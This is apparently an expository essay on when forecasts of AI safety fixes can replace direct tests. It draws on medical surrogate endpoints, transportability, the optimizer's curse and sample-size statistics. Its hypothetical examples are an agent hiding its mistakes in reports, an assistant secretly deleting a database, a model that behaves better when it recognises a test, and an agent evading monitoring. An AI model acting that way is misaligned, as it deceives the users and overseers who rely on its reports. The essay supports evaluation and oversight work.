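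Garg and colleagues' own method, ATC, uses a model's confidence. It finds the threshold at which the share of familiar cases above it equals the model's known accuracy, then predicts that accuracy on new data will equal the share above the same threshold. On most datasets the prediction was off by about 1 to 7 percentage points. The errors were larger when a familiar category contained new kinds of object, as if a model trained on brown bears had to recognize polar bears:

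| Dataset | Average error, familiar kinds | Average error, new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Living-17 | 4.2 points | 11.4 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 points | 18.3 points |

A predictor's record on one kind of change can be useless for judging how well it will work on another. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten predictors on 29 datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance for three of the best. Agreement uses how much models agree with one another, and COTT compares the labels a model predicts with the mix of labels in the old data.

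| Predictor | Blurred or noisy photos | New backgrounds | Hair color in blond men | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Agreement | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| COTT | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.83 | −0.85 |

In the hair-color data, most training photos showed blond women or dark-haired men. The models learned to use sex as a cue for hair color and often labeled blond men "not blond" with high confidence, which misleads any predictor based on confidence. A safety predictor could fail in the same way if every fault in its development data involved flattering language and it was then applied to a new behavior, such as concealment, that does not. Billa's *A*_lin also lost most of its correlation with steering success when the concepts were no longer matched in format.

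Passing one unfamiliar test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. They checked whether a model that did better than expected on one dataset, given its accuracy on familiar data, also did better than expected on another. The relationship was positive for some models and negative for others, even for the same pair of datasets. The study covers only one task, but it gives the developer a reason not to treat the fix's success on several faults as strong evidence that it will work on a new one.

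### Knowing which mechanisms differ

An intervention's effect is harder to carry over than a model's accuracy, because it depends on what causes the behavior. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the result of an experiment in one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, then

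effect in New York = Σ (effect at age *z* in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged *z*)

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill, which depends on age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, and that average skill differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers learn languages at a younger age, but it needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why average skill differs.

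Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They add a square pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. They assume that any variable without a square arises the same way in both.

The developer's situation can be drawn as a simple diagram in which the fix and whether the user reveals which answer they hope for both affect whether the assistant hides a mistake. Suppose that in chat, the fix makes the assistant hide mistakes 30 percentage points less often when the user reveals a hope and has no effect otherwise. If users reveal a hope in 80% of chats and 20% of agent tasks, the average reduction is 24 points in chat and should be 6 points in agent tasks.

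The developer can do that calculation without testing the fix on agents, and it is correct if the only square points at the user's hopes. But agents may also hide mistakes for a reason absent in chat, such as earlier training that rewarded reports of completed tasks. A second square then points at concealment itself, and the developer can't calculate the fix's effect on agents from the chat results alone.

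Pearl and Bareinboim's theory keeps the outcome the same and changes only the population, so a new behavior adds another problem. The developer's fix may have reduced flattery by weakening a general tendency to please the user, which also causes concealment, or it may have acted on flattery alone. Both causal diagrams fit the developer's success, so we can't tell from that success whether the fix would also reduce concealment.

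The theory can also show that a result does carry over. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a criterion for deciding this from any such diagram, but someone has to supply the diagram. Developers have an advantage over doctors here because they can change a model's activations directly and see which behaviors change. But to test the arrow to concealment, they would still need tasks on which the agent makes mistakes.

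### When a better score comes with a worse outcome

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a convenient stand-in for the outcome that matters. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is valid. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. *Informed decision‐making* gives the original version for survival times, which in simplified form is

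P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when this condition fails. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and that these can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. Suppressing the extra beats was therefore expected to save lives. The trial began in 1987 and enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 received either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo.

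The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times the risk of death from an abnormal rhythm (1.7 to 7.9). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. A follow-up trial of another drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

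Internal-state scores can fail in the same way. Suppose that without any fix, an agent hides mistakes in 50% of reports that score high on a "deception" direction and in 10% of reports that score low. If Prentice's condition held, a fix that turned every high score into a low one would cut concealment to 10%. But a fix that removes this direction from the activations always sets the score to zero, whether or not the reports become more honest.

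Chen and colleagues' data filtering improved results on multiple-choice tests but showed no clear benefit in longer audits, possibly because multiple-choice tests are also surrogates.

Prentice's condition may be too strict to require in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers often check whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate, which is one of four conditions listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*. However, a surrogate can pass this check because the study is too small to detect any remaining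 effect.

Some surrogates predict better than others. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that internal features that help cause an answer predict correctness on altered prompts more reliably than other features do. A developer can also check a score on behaviors that already have direct test results, by comparing outputs produced with and without the fix that received the same score. If the outputs with the fix are less honest than those without it, the score misses part of the fix's effect.

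A surrogate can also become less reliable once people act on it. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of cholesterol. If cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers will look for ways to lower it directly, and that relationship may not hold for people who take those drugs.

### Choosing the fix that the predictor favors

Suppose four fixes would each reduce concealment by 20 points, and a predictor forecasts reductions of 10, 15, 25 and 30. Its errors average zero, but the developer will choose the fix with the forecast of 30 and get a reduction of only 20. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

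*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when someone picks the best of *K* measured candidates. It applies equally to forecasts with the same kind of random error:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) σ κ + *c*

Here *h*² is the share of the variation in forecasts that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. The last term, *c*, is the average shared error from the cases used for selection. It is zero if those cases are fresh.

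Suppose real reductions average 20 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the predictor's errors also have a standard deviation of 5. Then *h*² is 0.5 and σ is about 7.1. With *c* at zero, the averages are:

| Number of fixes compared | Forecast for the chosen fix | Its real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 30.9 | 25.4 |
| 100 | 37.7 | 28.9 |

Using the predictor still helps, because the fix it selects is better than average, but its forecast for that fix is too high. A developer who needs a reduction of 30 points would, based on the forecast, accept the typical top pick out of ten, which achieves only about 25.

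Harmful fixes can also receive favorable forecasts. With the same error, a fix that increases concealment by 5 points has a 16% chance of being forecast to reduce it. In those cases, the predicted reduction averages 2.6 points.

The problem can get worse if the developer keeps revising a fix until it scores well on the predictor, because some revisions raise the score without making the fix work better. Braun's instruction prompts, for example, made the training examples agree more closely but did not make steering more effective.

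One remedy is to keep some behaviors out of the selection and test only the chosen fix on them. Random errors in those results didn't influence the choice, so they don't systematically favor the chosen fix. This works only once, because if the developer sees a poor result and goes back for another fix, the held-out behaviors become part of the selection. Using fresh cases only to make the choice isn't enough, because that removes *c* but leaves the rest of the overstatement.

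The developer can also shrink each forecast toward the average. In the example, multiplying the winner's lead of 10.9 points by *h*² gives 5.4, and adding that to the average gives the correct estimate of 25.4. Shrinking doesn't change which fix ranks first if all the forecasts are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* shows that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to find the best option or to estimate the effect of the chosen one. To estimate *h*², the developer needs past forecasts with matching test results.

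Refitting the predictor on new results also helps, provided they include a random sample of the fixes it predicted would fail. Otherwise, the data won't show which of those fixes would have worked. But neither refitting nor held-out tests can make up for a lack of variety in the cases. If all the new cases are chats, they correct the forecasts for chats but leave the forecast for concealment in agents as uncertain as before.

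## How accurate a prediction must be to replace a test

Predictors and direct tests both miss some failures. Whether a developer should skip a test depends on how often interventions fail after the predictor has passed them, how likely the test is to catch those failures, and how much a failure and a test each cost. No study of safety interventions reports all of these, so the examples here use invented costs.

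### When skipping the test is cheaper

Suppose a predictor has passed the flattery fix for use against concealed mistakes. Let *q* be the failure rate after a pass, *L* the loss if the developer deploys a fix that fails, *C* the cost of the direct test and *s* the chance that the test detects a failure. Skipping the test has an expected cost of *qL*. Running it costs *C*, plus the expected loss from failures that the test misses, which is *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. Skipping is therefore cheaper when

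*qL* < *C* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L*

which simplifies to

*q* × *s* × *L* < *C*

The left side is the average loss that the test would prevent. If the test costs $20,000 and catches 90% of failures, and a failure costs $2 million, skipping the test is cheaper only when *q* is below about 1.1%. If the predictor also costs money, *C* should be the test's cost minus the predictor's. For concealment that difference could be small, since some predictors need example reports, and producing those is a good part of the work of building the test.

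The simple rule leaves out what happens when the test reports a failure. The developer then has to repair or replace the fix, at a cost *R*. The test may also fail a fix that works, with probability *f*, and the developer then pays *R* for nothing. With both costs included, skipping is cheaper when

*q* × *s* × (*L* − *R*) < *C* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *R*

Both costs favor skipping the test. If *R* is $200,000 and *f* is 5%, the limit on *q* rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. The repair cost matters less if the developer would have to make the same repair after a failed deployment, because *L* then already includes it.

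The developer can also replace the fix without testing it. If the replacement is sure to work, this costs *R* regardless of *q*. With the same numbers, deploying the fix untested is cheapest when *q* is below 1.8%, testing it is cheapest between 1.8% and about 46%, and replacing it without testing is cheapest above that.

Doctors face the same three choices: treat the patient, test first, or do neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the two thresholds that separate these choices. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that a test makes sense only if its result could change the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that a doctor would start treatment even after a negative result. Similarly,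 if a company will release its assistant on a fixed date whatever the concealment test shows, the test cannot prevent any loss from that release.

### The accuracy that the rule requires

The failure rate after a pass rises with the base rate of failure, *b*. If *m* is the share of failing interventions that the predictor passes and *w* is the share of working ones that it wrongly flags, then

*q* = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*))

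In AlignmentForecastBench, which concerns harm from fine-tuning, the base rate of failure is about 22% and the best balanced accuracy is 69.7%. Chen and colleagues report only this average of the accuracies on failing and working cases, so this example assumes that both are 69.7%. Out of 100 cases, the forecaster would pass about 7 of the 22 failing cases and 54 of the 78 working ones. About 11% of the cases it passed would therefore be failures, compared with 22% of all cases.

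If a test catches nearly every failure and the failure rate *q* is 11%, skipping the test is justified only if a failure costs less than about nine times as much as the test. If a failure costs 100 times as much, *q* has to be below 1%.

Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy that a given limit on *q* requires:

(1 − *w*) / *m* ≥ [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *q*]

The left side is how many times more likely the predictor is to pass a working intervention than a failing one. This ratio is 2.3 in the illustration. It must be 28 for a *q* of 1% and 282 for a *q* of 0.1% at a base rate of 22%. The next table converts such ratios into the accuracy a predictor would need on both failing and working interventions, assuming a test that catches every failure.

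| Base rate of failure | *L* = 10*C* | *L* = 100*C* | *L* = 1,000*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No predictor needed | 83.9% | 98.1% |
| 22% | 71.7% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

For a new behavior, nobody knows which row applies. Even the 22% partly reflects the researchers' choice of datasets.

A developer can make a predictor safer by setting a stricter cut-off, so that fewer interventions pass. Suppose only a fifth of the working ones pass. At a base rate of 22%, *q* is then below 1% if no more than 0.7% of the failing ones pass. This would still save some tests, but the predictor's most confident forecasts would have to be extremely reliable. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the best forecaster's probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average. That is good calibration for a forecaster of this kind, but a forecast of 1%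 does not show that the real rate is below 1%.

### How many behaviors it takes to show this accuracy

To show that *q* is below 1%, someone has to run direct tests on interventions that the predictor passed. If *n* passes are independent and the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

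Supporting a failure rate limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 passes with no failures, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives exact figures of 299 and 2,995 for harmful answers in safety tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure of 2,995 for errors in reading financial documents.

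When developers validate a predictor for new behaviors, each pass should concern a different behavior. At the 96.5% accuracy in the table, the predictor would flag about a quarter of interventions, so getting 300 passes would take nearly 400 behaviors, each with its own direct test. A developer who tests everything anyway can build this record with little extra work by writing down the predictor's forecast before each test.

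A clean record is also hard to achieve. A predictor with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 passes without a failure. The developer can allow one failure by planning for 473 passes, or two by planning for 628, but must decide this in advance. If a developer plans for 299 passes but extends the trial to 473 after seeing one failure, the chance of approving a predictor with a true failure rate of 1% rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

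*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves a similar problem for direct testing. Its method runs an AI system on one task after another and updates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than bounds based on the standard estimator for unseen categories. The method covers behaviors that nobody thought to list, which a predictor for named behaviors cannot. But it bounds only the probability of new kinds of failure, and the rare ones that remain could be the most harmful.

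Existing studies of predictors are much too small to support a limit of 1%. The next table shows the upper bound each study would give if its predictor had passed every case and none of those cases had failed.

| Study | Number of behaviors or concepts | Upper bound on *q* after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | 24 concept families | 11.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | 30 held-out concepts | 9.5% |
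| Chen and colleagues | 16 failure modes, none held out | 17.1% |

None of the records was perfect. Billa's threshold for *A*_lin, for example, let through one failure in 12 on Gemma-2-2B, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 34%.

A correlation from so few cases is also imprecise. The correlation between *A*_lin and steering success across 24 families was 0.86, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.94. That interval accounts only for chance variation among similar families and does not include the drop that Billa found with less uniform concepts.

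### Why more prompts do not replace more behaviors

Fan and colleagues collected 1.4 million steered answers, which may seem like more than enough. But answers about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If *n* answers come in groups of *k*, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

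Suppose a study has 30 concepts, 1,000 answers for each and a ρ of 0.3. The 30,000 answers provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. A million answers per concept would still give an effective number of about 100, because it can't exceed the number of concepts divided by ρ. Even 100 is an overestimate if the developer wants to know whether an intervention works on a behavior at all, because a thousand answers about one behavior then count as a single result, though a precise one.

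Adding models has the same limitation. Testing 17 models, as Chen and colleagues did, helps show whether forecasts carry over to another model, but it provides no evidence about a seventeenth failure mode.

The choice of what to count can change what a result means. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users. Kaur also warns against counting each message in an expert's attack as a separate trial, because when each message is based on the last reply, the whole attack is one trial.

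The direct test can also be too noisy to confirm very high accuracy. Chen and colleagues simulated repeating their measurements with fresh samples and found that 2.2% of all results would change, including 5.9% of those recorded as failures. A predictor can't be shown to be 99.6% accurate against a test whose results change this often. With four times as many measurements per case, the share that changed fell to 0.5%. More training data of the same kind would probably not improve the forecaster's accuracy much, since it levelled off at about 1,000 training cases.

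Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a system that learns from past code changes and their test results, then chooses which tests to run on each new change. It ran a third of the tests that depended on the changed code and still caught more than 99.9% of the faults before other engineers saw them. Safety researchers have no comparable record of past interventions. New code changes also resemble earlier ones more than concealment resembles flattery, and engineers can usually undo a faulty change easily.

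### Losses that are irreversible or hard to price

The cost rule uses the average loss, which can be far from the most likely loss. Suppose the developer thinks a failed fix has a 90% chance of costing 10 times as much as the test and a 10% chance of costing 10,000 times as much. The average is about 1,000 times the cost of the test, so *q* has to be below 0.1%. A developer who considered only the most likely loss would accept a *q* of up to 10%.

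Irreversible harm raises *L* because withdrawing the intervention later can't undo the damage. A user may still find and fix a bug that an assistant hid in a draft, but can't recover the only copy of a database after the assistant deletes it and hides the deletion. Testing first also leaves the developer free to deploy later, whereas deploying first may cause harm that can't be reversed.

A developer that set *L* to infinity for a catastrophe would never skip a test, but it could never deploy the system either, because any real test misses some failures and the expected loss would still be infinite. For such harms, the developer instead needs to set a limit on the probability of failure and decide whether the system is worth deploying at all.

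Wrong predictions do more harm when failures are correlated across behaviors. Suppose a developer relies on one predictor for 100 behaviors, each with a *q* of 1%. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not they are correlated. If failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and usually only a few behaviors are affected. If every prediction depends on the same assumption and fails only when that assumption is wrong, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. That could be much worse than 100 separate failures, for example if an agent hides its mistakes and also evades the monitoring that would have revealed them.

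Correlation also makes each test more valuable. If all 100 behaviors fail together, one test provides information about all of them. If the loss is 100*C* for each behavior and the test catches every failure, skipping it is worthwhile only when *q* is below 0.01%, compared with 1% for a behavior considered on its own.

### Weak tests

The cost rule can favor skipping a test just because the test is weak, even when the intervention is risky. If *q* is 5%, *L* is 100*C* and the test catches only 10% of failures, the test prevents an expected loss of 0.5*C*, which is less than its cost. But a developer who skips it and deploys still faces an expected loss of 5*C*. A better test or a different fix may be worth its cost.

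A developer can partly solve this by running the test more times. If a harmful behavior appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Kaur's figures, a set of 520 prompts has a 99.5% chance of revealing a behavior that occurs 1% of the time, but only a 41% chance at a rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance at 0.01%. *s* and *C* are therefore linked, because more runs raise both. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a method that samples the same prompts repeatedly, so the developer can decide how much sampling to do for more precision.

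Showing that a fix reduces a rare behavior takes even more runs than detecting the behavior. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts with the fix and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the behavior's rate from 1% to 0.5%.

More runs don't help if the test leaves out the situations where the behavior occurs. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real users' requests. The benchmarks may still resemble deliberate attacks, which the sample did not represent. But an agent can hide mistakes during ordinary work, so a test for concealment needs ordinary tasks.

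Kaur recommends measuring a test on a model known to have the fault. For concealment, the developer could use an agent that hides its mistakes and check how often the test catches it. The developer also needs to know how often the test flags a model without the fault. If a test flags 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, a clean result reduces the odds that the model is bad to one ninth of their previous value. If it flags 85% of good models instead, a clean result reduces those odds only to two thirds. Both estimates of *s* could be too high if the developer's own model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

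A weak test also distorts the record of any predictor scored against it. If the test catches half of all failures, 300 passes without a detected failure show only that *q* is below 2%. A predictor trained on the test's results may learn to miss the same failures.

A predictor with modest accuracy can be a better choice than the required test when that test is poor. Regulators long used a test on mice to determine whether chemicals cause skin allergies. *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) describes how the OECD, an international organization that sets standards for chemical testing, adopted three alternatives that combine laboratory tests, two of which also use computer predictions. The alternatives had a balanced accuracy of 80–84% against the mouse results for 168 chemicals. Against human data,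 which were available for fewer chemicals, they scored 69–88%, compared with 58% for the mouse test.

At a base rate of 22%, the sensitivities and specificities measured against the mouse test give a *q* of roughly 2–7%, well above the 1% required for a loss of 100*C*. The OECD's decision is still reasonable because the mouse test would have missed failures too. The evaluation also counted only high-confidence predictions, and Casati and colleagues recommend combining borderline results with other evidence. A safety predictor could likewise replace a weak evaluation that misses failures, but only if researchers could compare both with something better, such as verified records of what agents did in real use.

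### Behaviors too dangerous or too rare to test

Developers can't test for some failures directly without causing the harm. For example, a developer can't run an agent on a real power grid to see whether a fix stops it from causing a blackout. A simulation can replace the real system, but it is also a predictor, so the developer needs evidence that behavior in the simulation predicts behavior in the real system.

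Very rare failures pose a similar problem. Kaur calculates how well 100,000 independent trials can distinguish between two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even finding no harm in any trial can't halve the odds in favor of that rate. Kaur concludes that developers should stop relying on larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

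A predictor could provide some of that evidence, but nobody can validate it on failures that are too rare or dangerous to observe. The developer would have to validate it on related behaviors and assume its accuracy carries over to these failures. The cost rule doesn't apply because there is no test to skip. The developer has to choose between deploying with an uncertain *q* and holding the system back.

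### Fixed requirements or expected cost

A fixed requirement makes the developer run certain tests whatever the predictor says. Under an expected-cost approach, the developer decides case by case using *q*, *s*, *L* and *C*. The argument for expected cost is that developers don't have the money or time to test every possible behavior, so a rule that spends the same amount on trivial and serious failures leaves some serious ones untested. The calculation also makes the developer's assumptions explicit, so others can criticize them. Kaur uses the same reasoning to turn a stated tolerance for risk into a minimum number of tests. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially considered equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the developer needs 915 trials without harm to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

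The case for a fixed requirement is that a developer can get almost any answer from the cost rule by adjusting the inputs. If *L* could be anywhere from 50 to 5,000 times *C*, the limit on *q* ranges from 2% to 0.02%. The developer has an incentive to underestimate *L*, because testing delays a release while users and other people bear part of the loss from a failure. An outsider can easily check whether the developer ran a required test, but not whether it estimated *L* honestly. A fixed requirement also protects against honest mistakes, such as trusting the forecast for the fix that happened to look best out of many.

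Fixed requirements have their own weaknesses. They can keep a poor test in use, as with the mouse test, and developers may optimize for whatever the required test measures. Someone also has to choose the standard. In *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of treatments, proposes one for surrogates in cancer trials. It accepts a surrogate as valid if reliable studies show that effects on the surrogate correlate with effects on the outcome that matters to patients, and the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval is at least 0.85. IQWiG notes that no threshold is generally accepted, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the institute's cut-offs arbitrary.

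By that standard, it would be unclear whether *A*_lin is a valid predictor of steering success, since its interval starts at 0.70. To meet the standard with 24 families, the observed correlation would have to be at least 0.93. If the correlation stayed at 0.86, raising the lower end of the interval to 0.85 would take nearly 2,800 families. IQWiG also warns that a surrogate validated for one treatment may not be valid for another, so a predictor validated on steering would need separate evidence for fine-tuning.

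*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* (Lux, Böhme and colleagues, 2019) applied the standard to breast cancer drugs, testing whether delaying the growth of the cancer predicts longer survival. Across 16 trials with 5,324 patients, the correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.90, so the validity of the surrogate was unclear. In such cases, IQWiG can still accept the surrogate if the drug's effect on it is large enough. Lux and colleagues calculated that a drug would have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 40%, even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval, to support the conclusion that it prolongs survival. Only one of the 16 trials met that condition, and it did not find a statistically significant improvement in survival. A developer who accepts an uncertain predictor whenever the forecast benefit is large could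 likewise conclude that an intervention works when a direct test would not show it.

The two approaches can be combined. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) proposes that companies restrict projects with certain risks, regardless of the projects' expected value. For other projects, it recommends a pilot only if the information is worth more than the pilot costs or there is a separate reason to run it. A safety rule could likewise require direct tests for severe or irreversible failures and use a cost calculation to decide whether to test for others.

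For serious failures, choosing between a fixed requirement and expected cost currently makes little difference. When a failure would cost 100 times as much as a good test, the cost rule requires a *q* below 1%, and no predictor of safety interventions has been shown to achieve that on new behaviors. The developer with the flattery fix should run the concealment test under either approach, because it costs $20,000 and the possible loss is $2 million. The choice matters mainly for failures that cost only a few times as much as the test, where a predictor whose predicted passes fail 11% of the time could already save money.

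## Combining predictions with direct tests, in practice and in current rules

A developer can use a predictor to reduce the number of direct tests. If the developer runs some of those tests on randomly chosen cases, it can measure the predictor's mistakes and correct for them. OpenAI has tried another compromise, in which it has a new model answer old conversations before releasing it. Current rules also let companies replace some tests with checks that take less work, but set no numerical standard for those checks' accuracy.

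### Correcting many predictions with a few tests

Suppose the developer with the flattery fix runs the fixed assistant on 10,000 agent tasks in which it makes mistakes. Comparing every report with what the assistant did would take too long, so a language model grader reads only the reports and flags 20% of them as hiding a mistake. The developer doesn't know how often the grader is wrong.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the grader's average with a small number of direct checks. If *f* is the prediction for a case and *y* is the result of a direct check, then

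estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

The first sum covers the *N* cases that have only predictions, and the second covers *n* further cases that have both predictions and direct test results. The second term is the predictor's average error.

Suppose people check 200 further reports, chosen at random from the same kind of task, and find that 54 hide a mistake. The grader flagged 42 reports, missing 18 of the 54 and wrongly flagging 6 others. It therefore undercounted by 12 out of 200, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 20% + 6% = 26%.

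The uncertainty comes from both terms:

standard error = √(var(*f*)/*N* + var(*y* − *f*)/*n*)

This gives a 95% margin of about 4.8 points. The 200 checks alone would give an estimate of 27% with a margin of 6.2 points. Reaching a 4.8-point margin without the grader would take about 330 checks.

The estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader makes the margin wider. If the grader's answers were unrelated to the truth, the margin would be wider than without the grader. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the grader's answers a weight that can fall to zero. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points.

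The checked cases have to be a random sample from the same population as the unchecked ones, so checks on chats can't correct predictions about agents. The developer also can't use cases that helped train the predictor as checks, because its errors on those will be unusually small.

The result is an average, which limits its use for new behaviors. A developer with predictions for 1,000 behaviors and direct tests of 100 could estimate how often fixes fail across all 1,000, but that estimate would not show whether the flattery fix reduces concealment.

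### Choosing what to test first

When a developer can't afford every test, the cost rule ranks behaviors by the probability of failure, the loss a failure would cause, and the price of the test. A behavior that is less likely to fail can therefore rank higher if its failure would cause a greater loss or its test costs less. The figures below are invented and assume that each test catches 90% of failures.

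| Behavior | Predicted failure rate | Loss from a failure | Cost of the test | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in a new language | 40% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $3.60 |
| Concealed mistakes | 10% | $2 million | $20,000 | $9 |
| Deletion of users' files | 2% | $20 million | $30,000 | $12 |

The behavior with the lowest predicted failure rate comes first here. This order is only as reliable as the predictions, and a predicted failure rate of 2% deserves little trust if the behavior is unlike any the predictions were based on. The developer can allow for that by raising the predicted failure rates of unfamiliar behaviors or by testing some of them early.

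Testing the most uncertain cases also improves the predictor faster. If a predictor has a good record on similar fixes and puts a fix's chance of failure near 100%, the developer will probably learn little from another test. The developer can learn more when the forecast is near 50% or two predictors disagree. SteerBoost's search for a steering strength, which used about 60% fewer tokens than a simple search, also uses a predictor only to order the trials.

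### Testing some of the cases that pass

If the developer tests only the interventions that the predictor flags, nobody will observe a false pass. Suppose a predictor flags 100 of 1,000 interventions and passes the other 900. The developer tests all 100 and finds 60 failures. With no other tests, the predictor would appear to have caught every failure.

Now suppose the developer also tests a random 10% of the passes and finds two failures among those 90. Each tested pass represents ten passes, so the estimate is 20 failures among the 900. To combine the two groups, the developer divides each result by π, the chance that the case had of being tested:

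estimated failures = Σ *y*ᵢ / π*ᵢ* = 60/1 + 2/0.1 = 80

The predictor therefore caught about 75% of the failures. Pooling the tests would overstate the failure rate, because 62 of the 190 tested cases failed (33%), while the estimated rate is 8%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when the patients who receive the definitive test are mostly those who screened positive.

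The random share has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the failure rate. With two failures in 90 tests, the true failure rate after a pass could still be nearly 7%, or about 60 failures among the 900. A smaller share can still reveal a large change. If the failure rate after a pass rises to 5%, for example because the company starts using a new kind of model, 60 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

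The fixes to test directly have to be picked at random from those predicted to work. A team that picks them itself may choose the ones it expects to do well. Random selection also gives the team less reason to adjust a fix until it gets a favorable prediction, because the team can't foresee which fixes will be tested.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Testing can also end early when the results are clear, but the error guarantee of an ordinary statistical test holds only if the plan is fixed in advance.

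A running evidence score needs no such plan. Suppose the developer wants to show that the fixed assistant hides fewer than 10% of its mistakes, and hopes that the true rate is about 2%. The score *E* starts at 1. After each randomly chosen task, the developer multiplies it by

- 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, if the report admits the mistake
- 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, if the report hides it

Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a rate of 2% divided by its probability at a rate of 10%. If the true rate is 10% or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so *E* does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The developer can therefore check *E* after every task and approve the fix once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of approving a fix that leaves the true rate at 10% or more.

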